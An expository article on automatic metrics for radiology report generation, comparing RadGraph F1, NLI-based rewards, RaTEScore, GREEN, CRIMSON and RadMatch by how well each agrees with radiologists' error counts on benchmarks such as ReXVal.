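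If a draft says "Small left pleural effusion. There is a pneumothorax", ordinary entity overlap finds the same five entities as in the reference and gives a perfect score. In RadGraph, the label for pneumothorax changes from absent in the reference to present in the draft, so only four of the five entities match. Entity F1 falls to 0.8, relation F1 stays at 1, and the combined score is 0.90.

The label detects the error, but the penalty is small compared with those for other changes:

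| Draft | Entity overlap without labels | RadGraph F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Small left pleural effusion. There is a pneumothorax. | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Small right pleural effusion. No pneumothorax. | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Tiny left pleural effusion. No pneumothorax. | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Small left pleural effusion. | 0.89 | 0.94 |

The formula counts matching words and labels without weighting them by how much each one matters to the patient. Writing "tiny" for "small" therefore lowers the score more than inventing a pneumothorax, which can be an emergency, and exactly as much as putting the effusion on the wrong side.

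### Entity matching and NLI as training rewards

Before RadGraph, Miura, Zhang and colleagues (2020) used entity matching to train a report generator in *Improving Factual Completeness and Consistency of Image-to-Text Radiology Report Generation*. Their simpler reward is the F1 between the entities in the draft and those in the reference report. It doesn't label entities as absent, so a model can be rewarded for "effusion" even if the radiologist wrote that there was none.

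Their other reward adds an NLI model. For each entity, the program finds the sentence in the other report that is most similar to the one containing the entity. A shared entity loses its credit if the NLI model finds a contradiction between the two sentences, and an unshared entity gains credit if the matched sentence entails its own. In one of their examples, a draft says that a left-sided pleural effusion has grown, while the reference says "There is no left pleural effusion." The simple reward gives credit for "pleural" and "effusion", but the NLI version does not.

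A general medical NLI model correctly classified only 53.3% of radiology sentence pairs. Miura and colleagues added 6,000 training pairs selected by rule from radiology reports, and accuracy rose to 77.8%.

They measured the effect on the drafts with CheXbert, a program that labels the conditions a report mentions as present. In the table, precision is the share of conditions in the drafts that the reference reports also contain, and recall is the share of conditions in the reference reports that the drafts also contain. Both cover five common conditions. All three versions also used BERTScore as a reward.

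| Added reward | Precision, MIMIC-CXR | Recall, MIMIC-CXR | Precision, Open-i | Recall, Open-i |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.3% | 67.5% | 47.7% | 46.6% |
| Entity match | 46.3% | 73.2% | 44.0% | 53.5% |
| Entity match with NLI | 50.3% | 65.1% | 48.7% | 46.9% |

Entity matching led the model to report more of the conditions that were present, but on Open-i the model also reported more conditions that were absent. The NLI version raised precision on both datasets but lost most or all of the gain in recall. On MIMIC-CXR, a collection of reports from the same Boston hospital, both versions had an F1 of 56.7.

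The paper's main result is a 22.1-point gain in F1 over the best earlier system. Most of the gain came from a different model design and from BERTScore, since F1 was already 54.9 without either entity reward. Two radiologists preferred the new drafts to the earlier system's three times as often as the reverse, but the new drafts they saw all came from the version trained without the entity rewards.

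Delbrouck, Chambon and colleagues replaced the general recogniser with RadGraph and reported gains of up to 25.3% on measures of correctness and completeness (*Improving the Factual Correctness of Radiology Report Generation with Semantic Rewards*, 2022).

### Errors counted by six radiologists

Yu, Endo and colleagues (2023) tested the metrics in *Evaluating progress in automatic chest X-ray radiology report generation*. They paired each of 50 reports from MIMIC-CXR with four real reports on other patients. Each of the four was the closest match according to a different metric: RadGraph F1, BERTScore, CheXbert or BLEU, which counts shared word sequences.

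Six radiologists counted the errors in the 200 pairs, treating the original report as correct, and judged whether each error was clinically significant. They counted false findings, missing findings, wrong locations and wrong severities. They also counted comparisons with an earlier examination that the candidate had added or left out. The resulting dataset is called ReXVal.

*RaTEScore* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2024) lists the published correlations between metric scores and the number of errors, measured by Kendall's tau with the sign reversed so that higher is better. RadGraph F1, the graph-matching metric, had the highest correlation at 0.515, but BERTScore, a general-purpose metric, was only 0.004 lower at 0.511. CheXbert had 0.499 and BLEU 0.462.

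Two later papers ran more metrics on the same reports. The middle column below comes from *GREEN* (Ostmeier, Xu and colleagues, 2024). The last column averages four results from *CRIMSON* (Baharoon, Heintz and colleagues, 2026), one for the set of reports chosen by each metric. The metrics GREEN and CRIMSON are language-model judges.

| Metric | All errors, 200 pairs together | Significant errors, average of four sets |
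|---|---|---|
| AlignScore | 0.32 | not tested |
| BLEU | 0.35 | 0.38 |
| BERTScore | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.56 | 0.58 |
| RadGraph F1 | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| GREEN score | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| CRIMSON score | not tested | 0.67 |
| GREEN error count | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| CRIMSON error count, weighted by severity | not tested | 0.78 |

ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap, did about as well as RadGraph F1. Ostmeier and colleagues also give RadGraph's correlation as 0.47 in their text, which would put it clearly behind ROUGE-L. Either way, this dataset offers little evidence that extracting a graph is better than comparing words.

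AlignScore, the entailment checker that had done well on news summaries, had the lowest correlation. One likely reason is that checking whether the reference entails the draft can detect what the draft added but not what it left out, and the radiologists counted both. Radiology wording also differs greatly from most of AlignScore's training data.

Zhao and colleagues point out that the dataset counts an error the same in a report of one sentence as in a report of twenty. *ReEvalMed* (2025) argues that a high correlation with these annotations is not enough to show that a metric is clinically reliable. The candidates were real reports written for other patients, so their errors may differ from those of a model that has seen the right image.

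### RaTEScore: synonyms and opposites

RadGraph F1 requires identical words, so "lung" and "pulmonary" do not match. Zhao and colleagues' RaTEScore instead compares embeddings from a model trained on medical definitions. It drops relations and sorts entities into five types: anatomy, abnormality, disease, ruled-out abnormality and ruled-out disease. It pairs each entity with the most similar one in the other report. If their types differ, as when a pneumothorax is present in one report and ruled out in the other, a learned penalty reduces the similarity. Each pair of types also has a learned weight.

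As a test of the design, a language model rewrote each of 847 reports twice, once with synonyms and once with the opposite meaning. A good metric should give the synonymous version the higher score. RaTEScore and CheXbert each did so for 67% of the reports, RadGraph for 46%, BERTScore for 14% and ROUGE-L for 12%. The last two did poorly because a negated copy usually shares more words with the original than a paraphrase does. RadGraph's labels for absence help, but its exact matching still penalises synonyms heavily, as with "tiny" above.

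RaTEScore agreed with radiologists only slightly better than RadGraph F1 did, with a correlation of 0.527 compared with 0.515 on ReXVal. On longer reports covering nine kinds of imaging, the correlations were 0.462 and 0.439, though Zhao and colleagues had tuned RaTEScore's weights on other reports from the same collection.

### Language models that count errors

GREEN asks a language model to list the findings that match and the errors in the six categories that the radiologists used. Ostmeier and colleagues trained a model with about 7 billion parameters to do this, using 100,000 pairs of reports that GPT-4 had annotated. The score is

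GREEN = matched findings / (matched findings + significant errors)

If the model judges the example correctly, the draft with the invented pneumothorax has one match and one significant error, so it scores 0.5. The draft with "tiny" scores 1. This ranking is much better than RadGraph's.

The plain error count correlated better with the radiologists' counts than the GREEN score did, at 0.79 against 0.63. This is partly because the score is a ratio, so a long draft with three errors can score higher than a short one with a single error. When two radiologists chose the better of two drafts, the score matched their choice 62% of the time and the count 57%, a difference well within the margin of error.

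CRIMSON uses GPT-5.2 and weights each abnormal finding by urgency, from 1 for an emergency to 0 for a harmless change expected at the patient's age. Baharoon and colleagues also wrote 30 test cases in which a metric has to rank drafts as three radiologists did. CRIMSON passed all 30, GREEN 10 and RadGraph 5. CRIMSON's perfect score is less impressive because the cases test abilities it was built to have, such as taking the patient's age into account. RadGraph's failures are still informative, since it passed none of the three cases about wrong locations.

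All these correlations depend on the benchmark. *Towards Better Aligned LLM Judges for Radiology Report Evaluation across Modalities* (2026) tested GREEN's prompt with GPT-4.1-mini on two other datasets and found correlations of 0.35 and 0.41 with expert ratings. The paper's own prompt, VERT, reached 0.37 and 0.44.

*RadMatch* (Corbière, Machado and colleagues, 2026) reports the broadest comparison. Its system has a language model extract the findings from both reports, match them, and grade each difference. With Gemma 4 31B, an open model, it agreed with radiologists better than earlier metrics did on all four benchmarks. On RadEvalExpert, where three report generators wrote the drafts, its correlation of 0.52 was more than twice that of the best earlier metric, so RadGraph F1, which was among those compared, must have scored below 0.26.

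Corbière and colleagues also used a single prompt to ask the same model for only the number of significant errors. The table compares Kendall's tau for the two methods. MetricEval-BodyCT consists of CT reports into which another language model inserted errors.

| Benchmark | Errors counted by radiologists | RadMatch | Single prompt | Agreement between radiologists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReXVal | all | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
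| RadEvalExpert | significant | 0.52 | 0.56 | not given |
| RadPref | all | 0.78 | 0.76 | not given |
| MetricEval-BodyCT | significant | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| MetricEval-BodyCT | all | 0.53 | 0.66 | 0.69 |

Language models that count errors therefore agree best with radiologists as of late 2026, but matching the findings one by one does not improve that agreement. RadMatch's lead over GREEN on ReXVal also disappears if GREEN's error count is used instead of its score, since both error counts reach 0.79. The newest model, GPT-6 Astra, does not help much either. It only tied the 0.82 that RadMatch scored on ReXVal with the open model Qwen3.8-27B, and it led on none of the other benchmarks.

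Matching does make the result easier to inspect. Radiologists who reviewed RadMatch's decisions on 60 studies confirmed 98.5% of its matches and 93.6% of the errors it counted. They agreed less often with its judgement of severity, accepting only 75 of the 100 errors it had called significant.

### Findings the radiologist left out

Better matching cannot correct the reference report. If the radiologist overlooked a small nodule, a draft that mentions it scores lower than one that also misses it. Correctly adding a routine negative can also lower the score. If the reference contains only "Small left pleural effusion" and the draft adds "No pneumothorax", RadGraph F1 falls from 1 to 0.94. Corbière and colleagues avoid penalizing such negatives by counting an unmatched finding as an error only if it asserts an abnormality, but they acknowledge that an unmatched abnormality may still be real.

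The opposite problem arises with comparisons. A radiologist can write that an effusion is "unchanged" after looking at last month's X-ray. A model that receives only today's image has no basis for that word, but it loses points for omitting it and gains them for guessing it.

Some unsupported findings are still plainly wrong. Merlin, a CT model, reported a previous hysterectomy in 86% of the studies whose reference report described a prostate. Corbière and colleagues also compared 13 CT models with a fixed template that describes every patient as normal. In 38 of 41 tests, the model's reports had significantly more serious errors than the template. Omissions by radiologists are unlikely to explain this, because on two of the datasets, 43% to 69% of the unsupported findings would have to be acceptable for even the most favourable model to match the template.

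### What a closed vocabulary makes possible

RadGraph's extractor, trained on about 425 reports, reached an F1 of 0.94 for entities and 0.82 for relations on reports from the Boston hospital. Goodrich and colleagues' fixed-schema extractors for Wikipedia reached about 0.66 for relations, even though they trained on millions of examples. The tests differ, but chest X-ray reports are clearly easier to extract from because they repeatedly describe the same few organs and conditions, and three relations cover most of what radiologists want to record.

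Radiologists also state what they did not find. Between 11% and 19% of the entities in the labelled reports are absent observations, so matching can often use a label for absence. News articles and contracts rarely list what did not happen, and their negations often apply to a whole event or condition rather than to one noun. Labelling "chief executive" as absent, for example, would not be enough to show that Keller did not stay on in that job.

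The advantage shrinks as the vocabulary grows. The recogniser behind RaTEScore, which covers nine kinds of imaging and 22 parts of the body, had an F1 of only 0.57 on its own test set, though its labels and test data differ from RadGraph's. Another field requires new labels, which *HARE* (2025) collected when it adapted the approach to reports on tissue samples, whereas a language-model judge needs only a new prompt or a few new examples.

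Graph matching nevertheless remains a standard measure. The public leaderboard *ReXrank* (2024) includes RadGraph F1 alongside RaTEScore and GREEN. *A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice* uses graph matching to compare report generators, and five radiologists also rated the reports from 300 cases.
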